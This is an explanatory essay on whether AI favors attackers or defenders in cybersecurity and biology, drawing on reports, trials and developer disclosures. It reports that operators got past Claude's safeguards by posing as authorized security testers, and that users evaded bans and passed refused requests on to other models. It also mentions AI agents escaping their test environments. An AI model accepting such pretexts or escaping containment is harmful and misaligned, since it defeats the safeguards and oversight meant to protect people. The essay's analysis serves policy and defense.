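Attackers have begun to hand much of their work to AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions, but the company published too little technical detail for outsiders to confirm the estimate. The operators got around the model's safeguards by pretending to be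 security staff running authorized tests. Some of the model's results were false, including passwords that didn't work, so people still had to check them.

In May 2026 Google reported the first case it had identified of attackers having a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with help from AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the attackers were criminals who planned to use the exploit widely against a popular administration tool, and that their own mistakes probably got in the way. Google told the tool's developer, which released a patch in time, probably in part because of those mistakes.

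Moody's found no public record of attackers running an autonomous campaign on the scale of the containment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the companies' own AI agents escaped their test environments. It thinks high computing costs and restricted access to the best models are holding attackers back, but expects neither barrier to last.

The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks are better controlled, but the network had no active defenders, so a model could act conspicuously without being thrown out. The results are therefore weak evidence about attacks on a company whose staff watch the network around the clock, where one mistake at any stage can expose the intruder. They are a better guide to the trailing-edge organizations that Murphy and Stone describe, many of which have no intrusion detection. A long run with a closed model costs about $85, so attacking such an organization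 would be profitable even if most attempts failed.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites, show how close the timing can be. Hacktron assembled the dates from reports by Amazon, the cloud security company Wiz and others:

- **October 17:** Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on one of its decoy servers. It doesn't know how the attacker had learned of them.
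- **October 21:** PHP's developers disclosed the flaws and released patches. Attempts to exploit them soon became widespread.
- **October 26:** CISA added both flaws to its list. On the same day the security company Dream Research reported that attackers had taken full control of 24 firewalls in four countries, two of them belonging to an organization affiliated with the US government.
- **October 28:** The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws. It listed 218 as vulnerable, 144 as fixed and 354 as still under investigation.

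Defenders were at least four days late, since no patch existed at the time of the first known attempt. They then moved much faster than Moody's median. According to Wiz, the number of vulnerable machines on the public internet fell by about 67% in the first week. But nearly half of the affected organizations still had at least one vulnerable machine, which matters more to an attacker who needs only one way in.

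The damage was smaller than this exposure suggests. Attempts were common, but confirmed break-ins were much rarer, and Wiz had not seen a complete one in its own data. An exploit built for one server seldom works on the next, so attackers have to rework it for each target. In Hacktron's test, only the two closed models succeeded at this task. For a few weeks in October, many unpatched servers were protected mainly by the attackers' shortage of labor, and open-weight models as capable as those two would remove that protection. Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' machines but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

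Two other cases from the same month show that an early patch may not help. Plex, which makes software for streaming home video, fixed a set of flaws in early August. A researcher published the details on October 16, and attacks began the next day against people who had not updated in over two months. Alpine Linux, a volunteer-run operating system project, tried to patch a flaw in GitLab, the software that hosts its code. It first installed the wrong version. It then installed the right one, but its copy of GitLab used a component the patch did not cover, so the flaw remained.

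### Short run and long run

Attacks on software are likely to become more common over the next few years, even if defenders keep finding most flaws first. AI has sped up finding flaws more than installing patches, and each patch gives attackers more to work from. Even the emergency response to the PHP flaws fixed only about two-thirds of exposed machines in a week, well short of the 91% threshold in the ten-flaw example. Automatic updates would help most where the supplier controls the software, as with browsers and phones, and less with the firewalls and remote-access tools that companies install at the edges of their networks. Krebs on Security quotes Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti as saying that such equipment and IT management tools account for 44% of the flaws exploited this year. Someone needs to monitor those machines and replace any that the manufacturer no longer supports.

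The long-run outlook is better for defenders. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security business, expects developers to build AI checks into the way they write software. He predicts that code will then be harder to exploit than ever, after a "critical window of risk" while companies repair their existing software. deSouza has security products to sell, but Murphy and Stone, who do not, also expect a significant shift toward defense, because AI reviewers will catch flaws before release. A flaw caught at that stage needs no patch and gives attackers nothing to study.

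Neither prediction includes a date. Fewer flaws per line of code may not mean fewer flaws overall if AI also leads people to write far more code. Murphy and Stone take no position on this question. Most software now in use was written without these checks, and some of it runs in equipment that its owners will keep for decades.

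## Why is biology thought to favor the attacker?

Defenders can't rewrite or replace the human body as developers can a flawed program, so they have to add protections such as vaccines or keep disease agents away from people. In *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND conclude that biology currently gives attackers a distinct advantage. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes the five differences behind their conclusion. Attackers gain from how fast disease spreads, the low cost of an attack, the range of agents they can choose from and their freedom to fail and try again. Defenders gain only from better access to money, equipment and knowledge.

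### How fast a disease spreads

A pathogen keeps copying itself after release while people are still developing and distributing a vaccine or drug. Suppose 100 people have caught a disease and the total doubles every week. After t days the total is:

100 × 2^(t/7)

If an outbreak starts with about 100 people infected and the total doubles every week, it reaches about 14,000 after 50 days and about 2 million after 100. Each week of delay in the response lets the total double again. If the total doubles every two weeks instead, it reaches only about 14,000 by day 100.

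No outbreak keeps doubling forever, because people become immune or more careful. Defenders also don't have to protect everyone. If each infected person would infect R others, the outbreak shrinks once defenders prevent more than 1 − 1/R of those infections, which is half when R is 2 and three-quarters when R is 4. Defenders who did this early enough could stop the disease without any medicine, though millions of people might have to change their behavior at once.

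Software can spread by itself too. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) mentions the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student meant to be harmless but that spread much more aggressively than he expected. But a patch can travel over the same network as a worm, and just as fast, while a vaccine doesn't copy itself as a pathogen does.

An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) claims that attackers are also faster before a release, because they can design and deploy engineered agents in weeks while traditional countermeasures can still take years. The writer, whose laboratory contributed to the design of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, is arguing for more funding for vaccines of that type. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), quote a Cambridge researcher who sees moving from design to the physical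 world as a major obstacle, because even an attacker with AI has to run repeated real-world tests. The attacker's speed advantage is much better established after a release than before it.

### Cost and the range of threats

Turner estimates that making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Defense costs billions because it requires billions of vaccine doses, stockpiles and trained staff, and governments have to keep paying for readiness whether or not anyone attacks. The attacker's costs may also have fallen. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the American policy institute CSIS, compares the US biological weapons program of the Second World War, which employed about 4,500 people and cost $60 million, with the work of two scientists doing medical research who recreated an extinct animal virus in 2017 for about $100,000.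 On the defender's side, a 2004 US law provided $5.6 billion for medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, antibodies and diagnostic tests), according to *Perspective on Improving Environmental Monitoring of Biothreats*.

The 56,000-to-one ratio between $5.6 billion and $100,000 compares sums that paid for very different things. In the $100,000 project, experts with a working laboratory produced a virus, not a weapon. The $5.6 billion covered many agents and came to less than $20 per American. Vaccine factories and hospitals are also used against natural disease, so only part of their cost belongs to defense against attack. A proper cost ratio would use the cheapest way of preventing the attack, which might be an arrest or a refused order for materials. These figures don't measure that ratio, though it probably favors the attacker once a contagious agent is spreading.

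The defender's costs are high partly because there are so many possible agents to prepare for. More than 1,500 known pathogens infect people, and engineered variants would add to that number. The attacker chooses the agent, the time and the place, much as the thief in the first example needed only one of 100 branch offices. CSIS counts 63 entries on the main US list of specially regulated agents and toxins, and about 150 in total when export controls are included, but a new agent would be on neither list.

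However, defenders don't need 1,500 separate vaccines. Many pathogens would make poor weapons because they rarely kill or seldom pass between people, and some protections work even when the agent is unknown. RAND recommended larger stocks of respirators and air cleaners against both a "fast" pathogen, which spreads rapidly, and a "silent" one, which spreads before symptoms appear. It had less to offer against a "saturating" pathogen, which persists throughout the environment, and called for research on sealed areas where people could live for long periods. With such protections, fewer threats need their own countermeasure, but some still do.

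### Failing and trying again

Aveggio and colleagues argue that attackers can fail repeatedly, while one failure by the defender could lead to a global catastrophe. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

This assumes that the attacker risks nothing by failing. If each failed attempt also carries a 10% chance of an arrest that ends the plot, his chance of ever succeeding falls to about 9%, however many attempts he plans. At a 30% chance of arrest, it falls to about 3%. A long attack gives the defender more chances to stop it, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* also lists the time an attack takes among the defender's advantages in cyber conflict. Arrests help less if 100 separate groups try once each, because catching one group after it fails does not stop the others.

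Defenders can also fail at one stage and still stop the attack at another. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from an AI model is one small step on a long path, with technical, operational and motivational barriers still ahead. RAND (2026) proposes nine safeguards to make this path harder, from limits on access to materials to systems for sharing warning signs among companies and governments. It expects such limits to work best against a lone person with few resources. A state or a rich group can get around them, so for these attackers RAND relies more on raising the costs and the risk of exposure. RAND warns that some of the safeguards will take years to build and that several will be less effective if the United States acts alone.

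### Who has the better tools?

Governments, universities and drug companies have more money and better laboratories than almost any attacker, and they can work openly. Turner says this gives defense only a slight advantage, which may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI spreads. For an index of AI tools for biology, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience examined 57 of the most advanced in detail and rated 13 as high priorities for reducing risk. Many of the riskiest were fully open source, so attackers can get them as easily as scientists can.

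Drug companies keep many of their tools and data private. Guerra told Axios, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that she would give only legitimate scientists access to the most easily misused datasets. Axios notes that restrictions on public data could slow research, which would also hinder defenders.

Someone with a free design tool still needs a laboratory and the skill to work in one. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports two experts' rough estimates of how many Americans have the resources and expertise to misuse viral genomes. One expert's figures imply about 6,000 to 30,000 people, depending on how many work in industry. The other estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working secretly at night. These estimates are too far apart to show how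 large the defenders' advantage in access is.

### Why a vaccine is not a patch

A company that finds a weakness in its software can usually do something about it. Banks, for example, hire experts to break into their systems and recommend repairs (Brent, McKelvey and Matheny, *The New Bioweapons*, 2024). A similar test of a country's protection against disease could reveal a weakness that nobody knows how to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system" or whether a small change could remove it. Weaknesses in the body are often fundamental, because a virus enters cells through parts that the cells need. A vaccine trains the immune system to recognize a particular agent but leaves those parts unchanged. For some viruses this training is very hard to achieve, and HIV still has no vaccine.

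Even when scientists have a vaccine that works, supplying it is usually harder than distributing a software patch. A finished patch is a file, and a billion copies cost little more than ten, whereas a factory has to make, check and ship every dose of vaccine. Once the factories are running at full capacity, supplying more people means building more factories.

Vaccines also take longer to test than software patches. Developers can run a patch many times a day on an isolated copy of the program, where a crash hurts nobody. Researchers have no equivalent copy of a person, so they have to vaccinate volunteers and wait for immune responses and any side effects. If a vaccine causes harm, doctors can't remove it from the body the way a company can usually remove a faulty patch.

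A website's owner can repair it for every visitor at once, and many programs update themselves over the internet. Health workers have to reach people individually, sometimes more than once. Some technology also has to be fixed one piece at a time. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a weakness in master-key systems, published in 2003, that let someone with an ordinary key work out the key to every door in a building. The researcher who found it knew of no simple and completely effective remedy short of replacing the system, and people would have had to do that by hand in buildings around the world. The industrial equipment that took weeks to update after Heartbleed was harder to fix than a website but easier than a lock.

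People also have to accept a vaccine, whereas a phone can install software updates automatically. Pandora Report (2026) describes an interview with the father of a girl whose death in the 2025 measles outbreak was the first measles-related death in the United States in a decade. He said the vaccine "has stuff that we don't trust". Measles vaccines have existed for decades, so faster vaccine development would not have addressed his objection.

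The success rates at these stages multiply. In a hypothetical outbreak, health workers reach 70% of people in time, 80% of those accept the vaccine, and it prevents 90% of infections among those who take it. Overall, the vaccine prevents about 50% of infections, a figure that corresponds to the fix rate in software. If each infected person would otherwise infect two others, this is just enough to stop the outbreak from growing. If each would infect four, the number of new infections still nearly doubles with each round.

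### Does publishing a weakness help the defender?

Shevlane and Dafoe developed their framework for scientists deciding whether to publish research that someone could misuse. Publication helps attackers who can use the findings and would not have learned them otherwise. Those who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Defenders gain if the information is new to them and leads more people to work on a solution, provided that a solution exists and does not cost too much to spread.

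By these criteria, publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, at least after the developer has had time to prepare a patch. Attackers could often have found the flaw themselves, and developers can usually write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Publishing research that helps people make a dangerous virus is less likely to help defenders, because fewer attackers could have discovered it alone and defenders may be unable to develop a vaccine in response.

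Knowing how to make a weapon may not help anyone protect against it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a uranium centrifuge, whose blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. They allow that publication may be worthwhile when scientists could develop an effective treatment within a reasonable time. But they reject the common excuse that another team will soon publish the same result, and argue that a researcher should instead ask which decision the whole field ought to make.

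The 2020 paper's description of software is now too favorable to defenders. It was written before AI could turn a public description of a flaw into a working exploit within hours, and before maintainers had thousands of unpatched reports. Publishing software flaws has therefore become riskier, which narrows the gap between software and biology. But most software flaws can still be patched, while some diseases have no comparable fix.

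### Contagious and non-contagious agents

Some biological agents don't pass from person to person. They include toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The case for an offensive advantage is weaker for these agents than for contagious ones:

| Asymmetry | Contagious agent | Toxin or other non-contagious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | Cases can keep doubling after the release | Only people exposed to the agent itself fall ill |
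| Cost | A small release can grow into a large outbreak | More victims require more of the agent |
| Range of threats | The attacker chooses the agent, time and place | The same |
| Tolerance for failure | One successful attack could harm the whole world | One successful attack usually does local harm |
| Access to resources | Favors the defender | Favors the defender |

The speed of a biological attack depends almost entirely on contagion, and so does the claim that one failure could be catastrophic. If cases double every week, a contagious disease grows from 100 cases to 1,000 in about 23 days without further work by the attacker. To get the same increase with a non-contagious agent, the attacker would have to expose ten times as many people. *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents* lists transmission between people among the factors that determine whether a release stays local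 or becomes a large-scale crisis.

The defender's job is also smaller if the disease doesn't spread, because only the people exposed need treatment. An economic analysis of three possible attacks, discussed in *Biologic terrorism* (Russell, 1997), found that early treatment could greatly reduce deaths and costs. Russell stresses that this requires planning and training beforehand. Doctors also have to learn about the attack in time. A release into the air could kill thousands, and it might go unnoticed until patients began to arrive days later.

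The balance for non-contagious agents also depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to harm people in one city can choose among many unguarded places, which may give the attacker the advantage. Someone who wants to harm the whole world would have to repeat the attack in city after city, risking arrest each time. The attacker may again have the advantage when the goal is to kill a single person. Cross and Carus report that assassinations with biological weapons have always involved toxins, and they know of only one case in which anyone considered using an infectious agent. Guarding every dissident whom a hostile state might poison would cost far more than a single poisoning.

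### What holds attackers back

Contagion makes a disease hard to stop, but it also makes the disease a bad weapon for most purposes. Biosecurity professionals told Olvera that an attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it reaches. A government could vaccinate its own people first, but it would have trouble hiding the program. Bombs, guns and cyberattacks are cheaper and more predictable. AI makes some of these easier to use too, so Olvera doubts that AI has yet made biological weapons much more attractive by comparison.

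Cross and Carus make a similar case about states. They count only about two dozen countries with organized biological weapons programs since the start of the twentieth century. Most programs had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Such weapons also make a poor deterrent, because a state would have to announce that it had them, and so admit to breaking a treaty that nearly every country has joined. Cross and Carus think COVID-19 has made governments even less likely to release a contagious agent, because it showed how unpredictable a pandemic is.

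A weapon's unreliability raises how much an attacker must spend to succeed, so it directly changes the offense-defense balance. This is a good reason to think Aveggio and colleagues' list overstates the attacker's advantage. The danger to the attacker's own side instead makes an attack less valuable to him. That danger deters governments, which want to survive, but it deters few people who don't care who dies.

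Cross and Carus accept that exception. They believe that, outside governments, only apocalyptic groups are likely to seek a pandemic, and they say exhaustive searches have found no such groups today. This calls for caution because, by their own account, American intelligence near the end of the Cold War grossly underestimated a Soviet program that employed tens of thousands of people. A small group would be much harder to find. Olvera also warns that robots and automated laboratories could reduce the competence an attacker needs, and that economic upheaval could increase the number of people with a motive.

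## Has AI made a biological attack easier?

Biological attacks have been rare, which is puzzling if biology favors the attacker. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Hardly any graduates with doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences ever attack anyone, though American universities award nearly 10,000 of these degrees every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article on the dispute among experts.

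An attacker needs a motive, the practical skill to make and use a weapon, and money, equipment and materials. An AI model can't supply a laboratory and is unlikely to supply a motive, so the dispute is mostly about whether it can supply the skill, and to whom.

### Why attacks have been rare

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with a motive and plenty of money, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s but apparently killed no one with them. In 1995 its members released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50. Transformer reports that the release they had originally planned could have killed hundreds, and potentially thousands. The cult had the skill to make sarin, but David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says it never worked out where and how to release it.

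The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters, but he died before a court could test the evidence. If the FBI was right, the sender had both the skill and the materials he needed. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so the letters harmed only people who came into contact with the spores.

The Soviet Union had far more skill and resources, but its leaders risked losing their country if they used biological weapons, and they apparently never did so in a major attack. American intelligence badly underestimated even such a large program, so the small number of known attacks is poor evidence of how many groups could carry one out.

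It can also be hard to tell whether an attack worked. In 1763 Jeffery Amherst, a British commander in North America, plotted to infect Native Americans with smallpox. About a hundred died in the Ohio Country that year, but Transformer says it is unclear how many of those deaths came from his plan rather than from other outbreaks.

### A rare intention among more people

The expected number of attempts each year is the number of people able to make one, multiplied by the chance that each of them tries that year. If that chance is very small, attempts stay rare until many people are capable. The chances in the table below are invented, but the numbers of people in its first two rows are close to the low and high ends of the estimates Olvera collected for how many Americans could misuse viral genomes.

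| People able to attack | If one in a million tries each year | If one in 100,000 tries each year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | One attempt in 20,000 years | One in 2,000 years |
| 30,000 | One in 33 years | One in about 3 years |
| 1,000,000 | One a year | Ten a year |

Most attempts might still fail. At the lower rate of intention, a million capable people would make about one attempt a year, so if one in 20 attempts succeeded, there would be a successful attack about every 20 years.

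The number of biology doctorates gives a rough idea of how often trained biologists carry out such attacks. If 10,000 people a year have earned one since 2001, then by 2026 they have spent a combined 3 million years or so as trained biologists, not counting anyone who qualified earlier. Over that period, the United States has had no biological attack deadlier than the anthrax letters. When an event has not happened in n trials, a statistical rule of thumb puts its true rate below about 3/n. Counting each person's year as a trial, that is about one deadlier attack per million trained people per year. The estimate leaves out failed and foiled attempts. It also treats every graduate as capable, although most have never worked with dangerous pathogens, so the rate among those who could mount an attack may be higher.

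Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology draws a similar lesson from the record. She told Transformer that having the skill to use a bioweapon doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use one. But the rate of intention among people with doctorates may not apply to people who get their skill from an AI model and who, as Amodei fears, may have less to lose. If their rate is ten times higher, the right-hand column of the table applies.

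### Chatbots and design tools

Two kinds of AI matter here. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can explain, plan and troubleshoot in ordinary language. Biological design tools work on molecules, for example by predicting a protein's shape or proposing a new protein. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes a June 2025 roundtable where experts thought that language models might lower the barrier for beginners and that design tools might extend what skilled groups can attempt.

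Early skeptics argued that a chatbot could tell people nothing they couldn't find with a search engine. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, told Transformer that getting a complete answer to a typed question is starkly different from searching for the pieces oneself, probably without success. Biological design tools are still awkward for non-specialists to use. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and soon could not follow the technical labels.

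That difficulty may not last. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, expects that within a few years people will ask AI agents their questions, and the agents will run the specialized tools and explain the results. Most of the specialized tools have no safeguards.

In a RAND podcast (2026), Steph Guerra distinguishes between AI help with acquiring a weapon, getting around controls on materials, and designing weapons that don't exist in nature. Most tests measure help with producing a pathogen in the laboratory. Götting says experts understand less about how AI could help with the operational side of an attack, which is where Aum Shinrikyo's subway attack fell short. A model that was no help with laboratory work could still be dangerous if it helped with logistics.

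### From written plans to laboratory work

Anthropic ran one of the first controlled tests of uplift in 2025, with a design described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. None of the six other AI companies the institute examined had a comparable trial.

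*How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without it. The difference was large, but the groups were small, and the participants only had to write a plan, which can score well even if its author could never carry it out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could do the physical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work either with AI models and the internet (77 people) or with the internet but no AI tools (76 people). Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks imitated building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The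 AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 in the AI group did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also grew cells about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

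A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of beginners would succeed without AI, the estimate implies that about 14% would succeed with it, with a range of about 7% to 26%. In the same model, the estimated effect on the full core sequence is 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Compounding the 1.42 across the sequence would be wrong, because the success rates for later tasks already count people who never reached them as failures.

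Participants with AI found it less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to carry out the physical steps. The models often made mistakes in the task that required choosing the right genetic material, and beginners may not know enough to notice them. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to improve results.

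### What the trial can't rule out

The trial was too small to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. The tasks proved much harder than either group expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. It is good evidence against an enormous effect of AI on beginners in mid-2025, but not against a moderate one.

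Unlike real attackers, the trial's participants didn't have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one continuous project. A beginner's chance of making a dangerous virus would therefore be lower than the participants' success rates.

On the other hand, models available in late 2026 may provide more uplift than was measured in the trial. Most of the trial's models had come out by June 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer of the kinds of errors that held participants back, and that people are getting better at using AI. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. If open-weight models are no further behind closed models in biology than in general, anyone can now download a model at least as strong as the ones in the trial.

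Studies in this field generally lag behind current AI models. A participant at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable said that the studies shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Laboratory trials are especially slow because researchers have to wait for cells to grow.

The trial also did not include people who already had some training. A beginner may not recognize a wrong answer, whereas a biologist can discard it and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues give this as one reason AI has visibly sped up the work of trained researchers but helped their participants so little. AI could therefore make a skilled group more dangerous while barely increasing the number of people who can carry out an attack.

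### The developers' thresholds

AI companies can't wait for an eight-week trial each time they finish a model, so several have set thresholds of dangerous capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "high" threshold covers models that could substantially increase the likelihood and frequency of biological terrorism. In April 2025, the company concluded that its models were approaching that level.

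Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes the 2.53-fold result as enough to trigger them, but Anthropic called the step precautionary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. News reports about thresholds often miss that failing to rule out a danger does not show that it exists.

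Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for weapons that already exist and CB-2 for new ones. In July 2026 Anthropic said it was treating Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

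Anthropic's June 2026 report, *Claude Fable 5*, covers its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company again judged that neither model crossed CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources.

These two statements are compatible because of how Anthropic defines CB-2. The threshold originally described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that under the revised wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but taken literally, the new wording is harder to meet, since a model could save a capable team a great deal of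 time without replacing its rarest expert. A finding that a model has not reached CB-2 is therefore weak evidence that it could not substantially help a skilled group.

Outsiders can check these judgments only in part. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the public evidence for Anthropic's finding that a later model, Mythos 5.1, had not reached CB-2. It notes that the assessment depends heavily on tests that need many hours of human work. The newest automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. Human testing is more realistic than automated questions, but it is hard for a company to repeat for every new release and even harder for outside researchers.

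### Viruses that AI designed

In August 2026, *Science* published the first complete virus genomes designed by generative AI. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, not people. A team from Stanford University and the nonprofit Arc Institute designed the genomes with Evo 1 and Evo 2, models that predict genetic sequences much as a chatbot predicts words.

The models produced thousands of candidates, and Watson's *KI-generierte Viren funktionieren im Labor* reports that the team chose 302 for testing. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) says that the researchers built 285 of these and that 16 of them (5.6%) produced working phages. Some of the 16 killed bacteria better than the natural phage used for comparison. A mixture of them also worked against bacteria that had become resistant to that phage, which could be useful when antibiotics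 fail.

According to the Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature*, some of the AI-designed viruses had between 67 and 392 new mutations compared with their closest natural relative, and one might count as a new species. The team had left viruses that infect humans, animals or plants out of the training data. The team hopes the method will lead to larger and more complex genomes (Ozkan, 2026, *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time*).

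A failure rate of 94% hardly matters for phages, because researchers can test hundreds of designs on harmless bacteria and keep the few that work. Nobody can run similar tests to find out whether a new virus would spread among people. This limit slows attackers as well as vaccine developers, though some attackers would have fewer scruples about testing.

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. It found that AI tools could already design simple molecules such as toxins, but were too poor at predicting how a virus causes disease and spreads to design one capable of a pandemic. The phage experiment doesn't overturn this conclusion, because a phage that kills bacteria in a dish has passed a much simpler test than a virus would face in a human population with immune defenses. Toxins are a more immediate concern,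 though they are not contagious.

The National Academies expected the limit to weaken if prediction improved or if automated laboratories made testing much easier. An attacker also may not need a new design. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, who wrote a commentary on the phage results in *Science*, want laws requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material. Such screening would apply to known pathogens as well as new ones.

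### Five cases at Anthropic

Trials and thresholds concern what people could do with AI, but a company can also look at what its customers have tried to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research that it thought could support weapons development.

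All five involved working scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic did not name them and said it couldn't assert that they meant any harm. The topics included bird flu, the virus family that includes smallpox, and redesigning toxins. Such research can help prepare for a natural pandemic or lead to a vaccine, but an attacker could also use the results.

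*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes two of the cases. In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better able to evade the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic found a link to a military research institute. The researchers were reaching Claude through an intermediary that disguised their location and passed any request Claude refused to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later returned under new identities.

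In the other case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters blocked the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones until Anthropic stopped the work.

Anthropic has acknowledged that it could not tell whether the research was legitimate. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company chose caution because missing a real plot could do so much harm. Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic cảnh báo nguy cơ AI bị lợi dụng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, adds that one 30-day review found about 35 cases of worrying research. At that rate, a company would find more than 400 a year. It is hard to believe that more than a handful would be weapons projects, so the figure mainly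 reflects how closely ordinary research can resemble weapons work.

The five cases are therefore weak evidence of hostile intent, but they are more useful as evidence about who gets help from AI. The people involved already had training and, in at least some cases, the backing of an institution. The trial of beginners left out this group. The chikungunya case also shows the limits of a ban, because a determined user can come back or switch to another model. A company sees only its own customers, so its report would never include someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

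### Alarmed and skeptical experts

Much of the disagreement among experts concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working beside someone experienced and that written instructions leave out. Skeptics consider it one of the strongest barriers to biological weapons. If they are right, a chatbot can't make its user competent just by reciting a textbook perfectly.

Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that the belief that difficult laboratory work requires a teacher creates a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and to earlier efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. If a motivated person can learn such work without a teacher, the barrier was already lower than safety assessments assume, and AI models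 can lower it further.

The Norwegian case is disturbing evidence of what one determined person can do, but it involved chemistry rather than biology. Living cells can die or become contaminated for reasons a beginner can't see. The case also predates modern chatbots, so it can't show how much difference they make.

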